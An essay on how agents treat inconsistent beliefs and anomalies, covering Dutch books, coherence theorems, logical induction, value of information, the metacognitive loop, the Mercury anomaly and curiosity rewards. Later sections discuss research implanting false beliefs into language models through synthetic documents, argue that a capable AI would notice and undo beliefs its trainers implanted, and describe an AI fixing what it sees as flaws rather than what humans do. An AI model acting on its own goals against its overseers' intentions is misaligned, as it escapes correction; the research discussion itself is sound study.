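But an inconsistent agent can also lose money to people who know nothing about its beliefs. Suppose one part of the factory program has a credence of 0.6 that there will be a parts shortage, while another part has a credence of 0.6 that there won't be. A warehouse charges 55 for storage that will save 100 if parts are short, and a haulier charges 55 for extra lorries that will be worth 100 if they are not. The program values each offer at 60, so it accepts both, pays 110 and gets 100 back either way. If both credences had been 0.5, it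 would have valued each offer at 50 and declined. The loss depends on the prices, because at 40 each buying both is a good deal, and at 65 each the program would refuse both.

The agent could also protect itself by refusing the second purchase. But to see why it should, it has to notice that the two purchases together return exactly 100, and by then it has found the conflict in its credences. The philosopher David Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, treats the fault as one of consistency, whether or not any money changes hands. Being more confident of A than of "A or B" is a mistake much like believing A while denying "A or B".

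### The accuracy argument

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce argued against inconsistent credences without appealing to bets. He considered how far an agent's credences are from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A common way to measure this is to square each difference and add up the results. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. Its error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an error of 0.50 either way, so even without knowing whether it will rain, the agent can tell that they would be more accurate.

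Joyce proved a general version of this. If an agent's credences break the rules of probability, there are other credences that obey the rules and are more accurate in every possible case, provided that the measure of accuracy meets certain conditions. The reason is visible on a graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the consistent credences lie on the line between them. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on that line, (0.5, 0.5), brings the agent closer to both possible truths.

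The guaranteed improvement is small, and few consistent credences provide it. Only a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51, with the rest on no rain, is certain to have a lower error than credences of 0.6 in both. Suppose the agent also has a satellite picture that it hasn't looked at, and rain follows pictures of that kind nine times out of ten. If it looked and moved to 0.9 and 0.1, its average error would be 0.18. Making its credences consistent without looking reduces the error by only 0.02. The agent therefore gains more by treating the contradiction as a sign that it should check the weather than by only making its credences consistent.

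Consistent credences can also be badly wrong. An agent with a credence of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain follows the rules of probability. But if it rains, its error is 1.62, about three times that of the inconsistent agent, and it would have been willing to pay up to 0.90 for a ticket that turned out to be worthless. Most agents have a reason to reduce their error only where accuracy serves their goals.

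Even an agent that cared only about having true beliefs might sometimes gain from a contradiction. In *Instrumental Justification of Epistemic Coherence Requirements*, Phillips (2015) imagines a mad scientist who offers someone a drug that greatly improves their powers of deduction, but only if his brain scanner detects that they believe both that seven is prime and that it isn't. Accepting one contradiction would then bring them many new truths. Phillips argues that such cases rely on contentious assumptions about which alternative belief states to compare. That may save a general rule against contradictions, but an agent acting on instrumental reasons compares the results it can actually bring about. If the drug would serve its goal well enough, it should accept the contradiction, though such offers are presumably rare.

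### Inconsistent preferences

Omohundro's argument about exploitation concerned preferences as well as beliefs. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that no theorem shows that an agent can avoid needless losses only by behaving as if it maximised expected utility. Writers usually cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but that theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they restrict only an agent's credences.

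Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

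An agent with a gap in its preferences seems open to exploitation. The owner of the egg and the dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by following a rule never to take anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

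In a footnote, Thornley considers John Wentworth's simpler rule of trading only for something strictly better. That rule would keep the agent from losing the dollar, but it would also make the agent miss gains. An agent that owned only the egg would refuse to swap it for the album, even if it could then swap the album for the egg and a dollar.

Some readers objected that the theorems Thornley discusses are plainly about coherence, whatever he calls them. He replied that they don't support the step from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility. A stronger objection is that an agent following his rule will eventually act as if its preferences were complete. Once it has chosen the album over the egg and the dollar, it acts as if the album were worth at least as much. That seems right about choices the agent has already made, but two agents with the same gaps in their preferences could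 fill them differently, so knowing those preferences would not be enough to predict what they do.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's defence of completeness relies on the principle that whether an agent's choice is rational depends only on the options still open to it. Thornley replies that even if rationality requires choosing this way, advanced AI systems might not do so. His criticism weakens the case that they will maximise expected utility, as Good's theorem assumes. It is a much weaker objection to the Dutch book argument against an agent with credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, because that argument assumes only that the agent wants money and bets according to its credences.

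Bales argues that full protection from exploitation may not be worth the resources it takes. Company boards often decide by majority vote, even in fiercely competitive markets, although this can give a board circular preferences when no single director has them. Effort spent on making an AI system's preferences consistent could instead go into teaching it finance. Choosing exactly as expected utility theory requires can also take an impractical amount of computation. He still thinks the threat of exploitation may push advanced systems towards consistency, mainly in the situations they are most likely to face.

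Grace (2021) defends a similarly moderate view in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She expects reasonable agents to change their behavior when they notice that they are giving up things they value for nothing. Her view fits the default claim, because a force can influence agents without always determining what they do.

### Why an agent might leave contradictions alone

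An agent can't repair a contradiction it hasn't found, and finding every contradiction may be impossible. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered checking beliefs for contradictions with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. Each independent belief doubles the number of rows, so ten beliefs need 1,024 rows and 138 beliefs need about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. It would not finish the table for 138 beliefs even if it ran for 20 billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe.

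Truth tables are a crude method. Modern programs often check many thousands of statements by ruling out whole blocks of rows at once, but nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* showed that the same difficulty affects bets. Suppose an agent sells n bets, each costing 1 and paying n + 1 if its own combination of three facts holds. The agent collects n in total, so it loses money if even one bet wins. It has therefore accepted a Dutch book exactly when at least one of the combinations must hold. To find that out, it has to check whether it is consistent for none of them to hold.

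Checking beliefs for contradictions is harder when they involve "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can settle every question about what follows from such statements. A more intelligent agent could find more contradictions, but it still couldn't check everything, so it would have to judge how much checking is worth the effort.

Sometimes an agent knows that its beliefs contain a mistake and should still keep them all. In *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in his book but admits in the preface that some of them are surely wrong. Suppose the book has 300 independent claims and the author is 99% confident of each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To have a better than even chance of no mistakes, he would have to cut the book to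 68 claims, losing about 230 true ones to remove two or three errors.

The author's credences of 0.99 in each claim and 0.05 in all of them together are consistent under the rules of probability. The contradiction appears only when he rounds high credences up to plain belief, as an agent with limited memory may have to do. He can tolerate the contradiction by avoiding any decision that would go badly if any of the 300 claims were false.

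An agent can also keep conflicting beliefs in separate compartments. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs on different occasions and hadn't put all three together. In *Seeing and Believing* (2008), Andy Egan argued that this division can help an agent that automatically forms beliefs from unreliable sources, because a false belief in one compartment doesn't spread to the others, and the beliefs in those may later help correct it.

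The division also keeps true information from spreading. If the factory program's purchasing records show a fire at a supplier but its transport planner isn't updated, the program will hire lorries it doesn't need. That decision depends on information from both compartments. Compartments work well as long as few decisions depend on more than one of them.

### How a repair proceeds

Contradictions rarely take the form of a belief and its direct opposite. The factory program might believe the following:

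- The machines will run for 500 hours between them this week.
- They make two gearboxes per machine-hour.
- Suppliers will deliver 800 gear sets.
- There are no gear sets in the storeroom.
- Each gearbox needs one gear set.

The first two beliefs imply that the factory will make 1,000 gearboxes, but the other three imply that it will make at most 800. No two of the five contradict each other, so comparing them in pairs would not reveal the inconsistency.

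Giving up any one of the five would remove the contradiction, and logic doesn't determine which one to give up. As Phillips points out, a rule against believing both a claim and its negation doesn't settle which to believe. The physicist Pierre Duhem similarly argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a physicist needs many assumptions to derive a prediction, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to beliefs in general, arguing that a person can keep any statement by changing enough of the others.

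An agent can therefore remove every contradiction it finds and still move further from the truth. If the program decided that a gearbox doesn't need a gear set after all, its beliefs would be consistent, but it would hire lorries for gearboxes it might not be able to build.

To choose well, the program has to consider how reliable each belief is. Suppose that, before it noticed the conflict, it treated the five beliefs as independent, with credences of 0.95 in the machine hours, 0.99 in the production rate, 0.95 in the deliveries, 0.80 in the empty storeroom and 0.99 in the need for one gear set each. The probability that all five are true would be about 0.708, so the probability that at least one is false would be about 0.292. If at least one is false, the probability that the storeroom isn't empty is 0.20/0.292, or about 68%. The probability of being wrong is about 17% for the machine hours,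 17% for the deliveries and 3% for each of the other two beliefs. (These add up to more than 100% because several beliefs could be false.) Looking in the storeroom also takes little effort, so the program should start there. If it finds 200 gear sets, both forecasts come to 1,000.

The agent may never have put its faulty belief into words. *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (Cignarale and Kuznets, 2023) gives an example in which two agents each receive a number and know that the numbers are consecutive natural numbers. Anna has 1 and Ben has 2 (the names are added here). Anna immediately announces that she knows Ben's number. This seems impossible to Ben because he counts 0 as a natural number. If Anna had 1, she would not know whether Ben had 0 or 2, and if she had 3, she would not know whether he had 2 or 4.

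Ben could remove the contradiction by concluding that Anna is unreliable, but then he couldn't use her announcement to work out her number. He could also remove it by supposing that she starts the natural numbers at 1, which lets him infer from her announcement that she has 1. Cignarale and Kuznets offer some guidelines for choosing a repair but don't claim to have a procedure that always finds the right one.

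Until the agent has chosen a repair, it has to limit the damage the contradiction can do, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. From "the factory will make 1,000 gearboxes", the agent can infer "the factory will make 1,000 gearboxes or the lorries can fly". If it also believes that the factory won't make 1,000, it can infer that the lorries can fly. It should therefore avoid using both forecasts in one chain of reasoning. It should also look for a plan that works tolerably well under either forecast, such as hiring the small fleet with an option on more lorries.

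Once an agent gives up a belief, it also has to reconsider whatever it inferred from that belief, such as the need to urgently order more gear sets. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) described a program that recorded its reasons for each belief, so it could trace a contradiction back to its assumptions and withdraw the conclusions that depended on them.

### Logical induction

The factory program had not worked out that its five beliefs conflicted. Standard probability theory cannot represent such an agent, because it requires that if one claim implies another, the agent's credence in the second is at least as high as its credence in the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because this is a mathematical truth, every claim implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian agent must be as certain of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Real agents are uncertain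 about such digits until they calculate them.

The betting argument has the same problem. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues note that a bookmaker can build a Dutch book against an agent just by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't. Only an agent that knew every logical truth would be safe. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, proposes a weaker standard that a computer program can meet.

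Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's credences as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.5 means that the agent will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The agent revises its prices every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to the list of proven statements. Traders look for mistakes in the prices, using only strategies that a program can compute efficiently. An agent is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this standard for any such theorem prover.

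A logical inductor gets better at noticing patterns, often long before it can prove the statements involved. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give a credence of about 10% to the claim that any given distant digit is a 7. It also learns to recognise claims that can't both be true, such as that a certain calculation will give 0 and that it will give 1. If its prices for such a pair kept adding up to much more than $1, a trader could keep selling it both shares, just as the bookmaker sold both tickets to the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The inductor comes to trust its future credences more than its present ones, so it expects further thought to improve them.

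These results don't rule out inconsistent prices on a particular day. Prices become fully consistent only in the limit, as the number of days goes to infinity. Each statement's price approaches a fixed value, because if it kept rising and falling by a substantial amount, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. These limiting prices obey the rules of probability. If the theorem prover can neither prove nor disprove a statement, the statement's limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1.

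Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and they have only poor bounds on how long the improvements take. It also does not make decisions, including decisions about what to think about, so it would not help the factory program decide whether to spend Monday morning on its forecasts.

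## Unexplained events and the decision to investigate

An agent finds contradictions by comparing its beliefs with one another, and anomalies by comparing its beliefs with what happens. A contradiction is always a sign of a mistake, but a very improbable event may just be chance, since things with a 1% chance happen about one time in a hundred, so the agent first has to decide whether an anomaly needs explaining.

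### Measuring surprise

The process starts with a prediction that gives a probability to each possible outcome. The usual measure of an outcome's surprise is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, so an outcome with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 1% gives about 6.6. The surprises of independent events add up because their probabilities multiply.

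An agent has grounds for suspicion if events surprise it more than its world model led it to expect, or if some rival hypothesis would make the same events much less surprising. A large total surprise is not enough by itself. Any sequence of twenty fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a million, which is 20 bits of surprise, but the agent should have expected 20 bits. Twenty heads in a row also carry 20 bits if the coin is fair, but they are grounds for suspicion because they would carry none if the coin had two heads.

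Suppose the factory program assigns a credence of 0.999 to its theory that machines and parts explain each day's output, and 0.001 to "something else". On any day, an unexplained shortfall has a probability of 0.01 if the theory is right and 0.5 if something else is true. After one shortfall, the credence in something else rises to (0.001 × 0.5)/(0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.5), or about 5%. A second shortfall raises it to about 71%, and a third to about 99%.

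The jump from 5% to 71% is easier to follow in bits. Each shortfall has a surprise of 6.6 bits under the theory and 1 bit under the alternative, a difference of about 5.6 bits. The theory's starting odds of 999 to 1 gave it an advantage of about 10 bits. The first shortfall removes a little over half of that advantage, and the second removes the rest.

Days without a shortfall are also evidence. Such a day has a probability of 0.99 under the theory and 0.5 under the alternative, so it roughly halves the odds of the alternative. After a single shortfall, six days without one bring the credence in the alternative back below its starting value of 0.1%. A program that updated only on shortfalls would lose confidence in almost any theory.

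The calculation also depends on the program's guess at how probable a shortfall would be under "something else", which isn't a theory and so doesn't determine that probability. If the program guessed 0.05 instead of 0.5, two shortfalls would raise its credence in "something else" only to about 2.4%. If it had started with a credence of exactly zero, no number of shortfalls would have changed that. The program also has to check that the shortfalls are independent, because if one faulty counter produced both, the second adds little evidence.

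### Choosing a test

Once the program takes "something else" seriously, it has to replace that phrase with hypotheses that make predictions. Suppose it thinks of three. The counter at the loading bay may be failing to count some gearboxes (credence 0.5), thieves may be taking them (0.3), or a worker may be scrapping them without recording it (0.2). The program can test these hypotheses, respectively, by counting the gearboxes by hand, putting a camera on the gate or looking in the scrap bin. Each test costs the same and shows for certain whether its hypothesis is true.

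The expected information gain from a test of this kind is the average surprise of its result. This is 1 bit for the hand count, 0.88 bits for the camera and 0.72 bits for the scrap bin, so the hand count is the most informative test.

If the program's goal is to deliver gearboxes and its only decision is whether to hire a guard, it should buy the camera, even though the hand count would reduce its uncertainty more. Suppose a guard costs the equivalent of 70 gearboxes and saves 200 if there are thieves. With a 30% chance of thieves, the expected saving is 60, so without a test the program would hire nobody. The camera lets it hire a guard only when there are thieves, which is worth 0.3 × (200 − 70) = 39. The hand count has a 50% chance of ruling out a faulty counter, which would raise the program's credence in thieves to 60% and make a guard worth 0.6 × 200 − 70 = 50. The count is therefore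 worth 0.5 × 50 = 25.

### The metacognitive loop

In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis turned this process into an algorithm called the metacognitive loop. A program using it notices an anomaly, assesses it and guides a solution into place. They wanted to make programs less brittle, and gave the example of a driverless vehicle in a race that kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't see. If the vehicle had expected to move forward and noticed that it wasn't moving, it could at least have tried something else.

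Their loop turns an anomaly into a contradiction. Suppose a program expects to meet someone for lunch at noon. At noon it adds "I see her" to its beliefs, but its camera supplies "I don't see her". A rule that looks for direct contradictions finds the pair. The program then matches the problem to "missed appointment" in a stored list of anomaly types and takes the first remedy listed there, phoning her. If nothing on the list matches, it can ask for help, use trial and error, put the problem on hold, give up or ignore it. It also tracks time, so a repair that is making no progress counts as a new anomaly, and the program must then decide whether to continue.

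Anderson and Perlis tested the idea on programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Each program moved around a grid of 64 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, the experimenters abruptly changed the size of the rewards. The larger the change, the worse the standard programs did afterwards. A crude version of the loop, which relearned everything whenever its expectations had failed three times, did better than the standard programs after large changes. A more careful version chose between doing nothing, making a small adjustment and relearning everything. If rewards started to come more slowly, for example, it first explored more for a while, in case it was going round in circles. It relearned everything only if that didn't help or if other expectations failed too. This version did best overall, although it underperformed after medium-sized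 changes.

These results support the cost-benefit claim, because the version that could choose to ignore an anomaly did better than the one that reacted the same way to every third failure. They are weaker evidence for the default claim, because the designers supplied the loop and chose what it would monitor. In the grid, it monitored the program's own rewards, so a change that didn't affect them would not have triggered an investigation.

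### Three explanations of strange orbits

In astronomy, the same reasoning can lead to a discovery or a mistake. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune within one degree of it on the first night.

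In 1859, Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun was moving round slightly faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. He calculated the excess as 38 arcseconds per century, and later calculations put it at 43, or about an eightieth of a degree. He proposed that one or more unseen bodies were circling the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan, and several reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting.

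In November 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of general relativity accounted for the extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit without another planet. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall had also removed the anomaly by changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016. But Hall had picked his number to fit Mercury, so the fit was hardly evidence for it. Einstein's equations contained no number he could adjust to get the answer he wanted.

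Le Verrier's second inference was reasonable at the time. Adding a planet had just worked, and Newton's theory had succeeded in so many other cases that a hidden planet was a more probable explanation than a fault in the theory. Astronomers couldn't tell from the size of the anomaly which explanation was right, so they had to test for the planet. Suppose an astronomer started with a credence of 0.8 in Vulcan and thought that each careful search had a 50% chance of finding it if it existed. After five failed searches, the credence should have fallen to 0.025/0.225, or about 11%. Astronomers could learn from the searches that Vulcan probably wasn't there, but not what the right explanation was, which nobody had thought of yet.

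### When to set an anomaly aside

Most astronomers kept using Newton's theory between 1859 and 1915, although they knew it didn't fit Mercury's orbit. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that such patience is normal and usually wise. Every theory faces some observations it can't explain, and a scientist who stopped to examine all of them would rarely get anything important done.

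One of Kuhn's examples is the Moon. For about sixty years after Newton's original calculation, his theory seemed to account for only half of the observed motion of the point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth. Some people, including Alexis Clairaut, proposed changing the law of gravity. Around 1750 Clairaut found that the error was in the mathematics, not the law. The people who had left the law alone were right, even though the mismatch was large and had lasted for decades.

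Kuhn suggested that an anomaly might deserve sustained attention when it calls a theory's basic principles into question, when it interferes with a practical use such as making a calendar, or when repeated attempts to explain it within the theory fail. He didn't think there was a general rule for deciding this.

An agent with a goal can compare what it would gain and lose by investigating. Suppose an investigation would use up the equivalent of 20 gearboxes of the factory program's output, and would save 200 if something other than machines and parts was causing the shortfalls. After the first shortfall, the program thinks there is about a 5% chance of that, so investigating would save about 10 gearboxes on average, and it should keep working instead. After the second, the expected saving is about 143, and it should investigate.

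This works only if the program remembers the first shortfall. If it dismissed each one as noise and reset its credence to 0.001, it would treat every shortfall as the first and never investigate. An agent can reasonably set an anomaly aside if it keeps a record of it and counts it together with later ones. Astronomers did this with Mercury, so Einstein had a measured figure to compare with the one he calculated.

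### The flat-Earth argument

Some false beliefs produce so many anomalies that a capable agent should have trouble keeping them. In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky consider an AI trained to believe the Earth is flat. They think the training might work on an immature system. But the Earth's shape affects how distant ships look on the horizon, how the planets appear to move and how long shadows are in different places. An AI that was good at prediction would run into these effects while working on other things, notice the mismatch and look for the reason. A scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would rediscover it in the same way.

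One of their examples is Eratosthenes, who calculated the Earth's circumference from shadows more than two thousand years ago. In the usual account, the noon sun on midsummer's day was directly overhead at Syene in Egypt but about 7.2 degrees from overhead at Alexandria, 5,000 stadia to the north. Since 7.2 degrees is a fiftieth of a circle, the circumference is fifty times that distance, or 250,000 stadia.

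An agent determined to believe in a flat Earth could explain those two shadows by supposing that the sun is small and only about 39,600 stadia up. But that height would also determine the shadows everywhere else. At a city 25,000 stadia north of Syene, the sun should be 36 degrees from overhead if the Earth is round, and about 32 degrees if it is flat and the sun is that close. The agent would need another excuse for this city, and more for the ships and the planets. Each excuse would imply other predictions that could fail.

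Soares and Yudkowsky assume that a far-future civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could build one that predicts the world very well and still believes the Earth is flat. They claim only that this isn't a realistic option for anyone who builds a superintelligence with tools like today's. Their conclusion is therefore a version of the default claim, with an exception for deliberate and very skilled engineering.

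They also say that the small anomaly in Mercury's orbit helped Einstein see that Newton's theory was wrong. Kuhn thought the anomaly had played no part in creating the crisis that led to general relativity. Einstein was mainly trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity, but he used Mercury as a test. In 1913 he and Michele Besso found that an early version of general relativity accounted for only 18 arcseconds per century of the anomaly, and he later gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. The anomaly therefore helped him choose between new theories more than it helped him notice that he needed one.

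Experiments on language models have tested part of the flat-Earth argument. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on tens of thousands of generated documents that presented a false claim as true. When the claim was plausible, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the models usually kept it even when told to reason from first principles, or when a second model argued against it over several turns. They held claims that contradicted basic knowledge less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

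This fits the idea that a false belief is harder to maintain the more it conflicts with other things the agent knows, but it does not support the further idea that greater ability makes false beliefs harder to maintain. Slocum and colleagues found that, among models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the larger ones held the implanted beliefs at least as firmly as the smaller ones. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference, and it changed position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning their established beliefs. The models also could not make observations to test those beliefs, whereas the flat-Earth argument is about systems that keep making predictions and checking them.

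Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train small models to believe any claim placed in a marked part of their instructions. Claims that contradicted well-known facts again held up badly when a user challenged the models. So did claims about events after the models' training data ended, although these conflicted with nothing the models knew. The models had no other knowledge of these events, so they tended to attribute the claims to their instructions. A belief can therefore be fragile either because other facts conflict with it or because it lacks support.

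### Research without an anomaly

In all these cases, the agent has seen something that its world model doesn't explain. In an online discussion in 2013, two people argued about whether an agent would also do research without such an observation. They imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and asked whether it would run copies of itself with different goals just to see what they did.

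One of them said the agent would not run the experiment, because nothing suggested that it would help the agent make paperclips. He said that scientists studied X-rays and radio waves before they knew of any use for them, but only after seeing effects they couldn't explain. He compared the proposed experiment to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a collider that smashes protein molecules together, when every theory predicts that nothing interesting will happen. The other replied that nearly all pure research has a low expected value unless one takes a very long view. Someone who knew nothing about electricity or light could not have identified radio as a good investment, so a rule of funding only research that looks useful would have missed it.

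The history supports the first speaker on X-rays. Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with cathode rays in 1895 when he noticed a nearby screen glowing for no reason he knew of. Radio waves fit his account less well, because James Clerk Maxwell's theory predicted them in the 1860s and Heinrich Hertz set out to produce them about twenty years later. A well-supported theory that predicts something new can therefore be a reason to investigate, just as an anomaly can. Neither reason applies to the protein collider. If the agent's world model couldn't account for people's reports of conscious experience, those reports would be an anomaly and could give the agent a reason to investigate.

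The second speaker was still right that an agent can't always name the benefit in advance, but it may not have to. If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* considers a patch of ground that looks odd for no obvious reason and might have treasure under it. An agent could use past cases to estimate how often investigating something odd turns out to be useful. It might then investigate every strange noise in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging is cheap. If one odd patch in 500 hides something worth 1,000, digging is worth 2 on average, so the agent should dig if it costs 1 and walk past if it costs 5.

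An agent can use this method only where it has past cases to learn from. For a completely new kind of experiment, it has to decide which past cases are similar enough, and two equally intelligent agents might reasonably disagree. An agent can therefore justify some research that looks useless, especially when it takes few resources, without having to investigate everything.

### Curiosity as a means and as an end

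People often investigate odd things because they enjoy finding out, whether or not they expect the answer to be useful. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a post on an online forum, distinguishes three meanings of "curiosity": a pleasure valued for its own sake, a drive that evolved because it helped animals survive, and useful behaviours such as paying attention to surprises until one can explain them. An agent with difficult goals probably needs only the behaviours.

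According to If Anyone Builds It, an agent that already estimates the value of information well would have no reason to give itself a love of discovery, which would sometimes lead it to spend time on useless puzzles. The article adds that even an AI that starts out curious might replace its curiosity with estimates of the value of information. That seems likely only if its curiosity serves its other goals. An AI that wanted discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to protect that goal as any other.

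According to a reply beneath the forum post, a superintelligent agent may be able to plan all the investigations it needs, but it has to become superintelligent first. While a system is still learning, it may be too poor at planning to see what it should explore, and a built-in drive would help it to improve. According to another reply, the value of such a drive depends on the circumstances. Curiosity is useful to an animal that lives long enough to benefit from what it learns and can't copy another animal's memories. If a fleet of robots pooled their experience, each could stubbornly follow one hypothesis until it succeeded or failed, and the fleet as a whole would still learn.

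In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained programs in 54 environments, most of them video games. They rewarded each program only for surprise, measured by how wrong its predictions of what would happen next turned out to be. Under one version of the method, the programs scored higher than a program acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, although the score played no part in their training. The programs learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

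But surprise can also come from noise. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the program a button that changed the channel at random. If there are 1,000 equally likely channels, each press gives about 10 bits of surprise, and this never falls, because even a perfect model can't predict the next channel. A new corridor is surprising only until the program has learned what is in it, so the program gets more reward in the long run by pressing the button than by exploring. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the result as a program that "learns to switch channels forever". Burda and colleagues reported a milder effect, in which the television greatly slowed the programs' learning but some still learned to reach the goal.

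The noisy-TV problem, as researchers call it, predates this experiment. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using prediction errors as rewards in 1991, and problems with random environments soon became apparent. The first proposed solution was to reward a fall in the errors over time. The television then earns the program no reward, because the program predicts the channels no better after a thousand presses than after ten.

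*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another method, which gives the program a fixed network with random settings and rewards the program when it fails to predict that network's output. The network always gives the same output for the same image, so a familiar channel stops being rewarding. But a television that never repeated an image could keep rewarding the program. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls reliable exploration around such distractions an open problem and proposes a new way to reward progress in learning. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) sets up further tests of whether this kind of reward can distinguish learnable patterns from noise.

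An agent that investigates only as a means to its other goals would ignore the television once it realised that no picture would change what it should do. It could still waste time if it mistook noise for a pattern, but it would want to correct that mistake. Rewarding a curious agent for learning progress doesn't protect it in the same way, because it could spend years making progress on something useless, such as memorising telephone directories.

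The difference matters more if the agent is powerful. Elon Musk has proposed making AI "maximally curious" in the hope that this would make it safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* argues that the plan wouldn't work, and that if it did, the AI would be dangerous. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* points out that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity, so a curious superintelligence might not keep them just because they are interesting.

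## Flaws in the agent's own reasoning

An agent uses its own reasoning to investigate an anomaly, and sometimes the fault is in that reasoning. To correct the fault, the agent has to regard it as a fault, find it and repair it, and it may have to use the same faulty reasoning to do so. The difficulty depends mainly on the kind of flaw.

### Four kinds of flaw

A false belief is usually the easiest flaw to correct. If the factory program wrongly believes its storeroom is empty, it can find the mistake by looking inside, and the rest of its reasoning is sound enough to correct it.

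A biased method of inference produces many false beliefs. Suppose the program forecasts the factory's daily output by averaging past days, but leaves out days when the line stopped, so its forecasts are about 10% too high. If it compares old forecasts with what the factory made, it will notice that they are consistently too high, and it can divide future forecasts by 1.1 before it knows the cause. But if it also leaves out the stopped days when it checks its forecasts, they will look accurate.

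Repeating a check helps only if it doesn't fail in the same way each time. Suppose a routine that inspects the program's code misses 20% of the mistakes. If each run misses mistakes at random, independently of the others, three runs will leave about 0.2³, or 0.8%, of them. If every run misses the same mistakes, 20% will remain however often it runs.

A missing ability can be harder to recognise, because an agent may not know what the ability would let it notice. Someone who can't tell red from green may learn this only from other people's remarks. Whether an agent can make up for a missing ability depends on its other abilities. A program that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, but one that is bad at planning has to rely on its poor planning to improve.

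However, an agent may have no reason to count a goal as a flaw just because other people think it is bad. If a program runs a gearbox factory and the neighbours want quiet nights, it can understand exactly what they object to and still run the machines until dawn, without making any mistake about how to get more gearboxes.

Soares and Yudkowsky write on If Anyone Builds It that an AI will fix what it "sees as flaws", which may not be what humans see as flaws. In their example, a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined is likely to become more dangerous, not kinder. Some people become kinder as they grow wiser, but Soares and Yudkowsky think these people are settling a conflict between kind and spiteful motives they already had. An AI with conflicting drives would have to settle the conflict using its other drives, which might be nothing like human ones.

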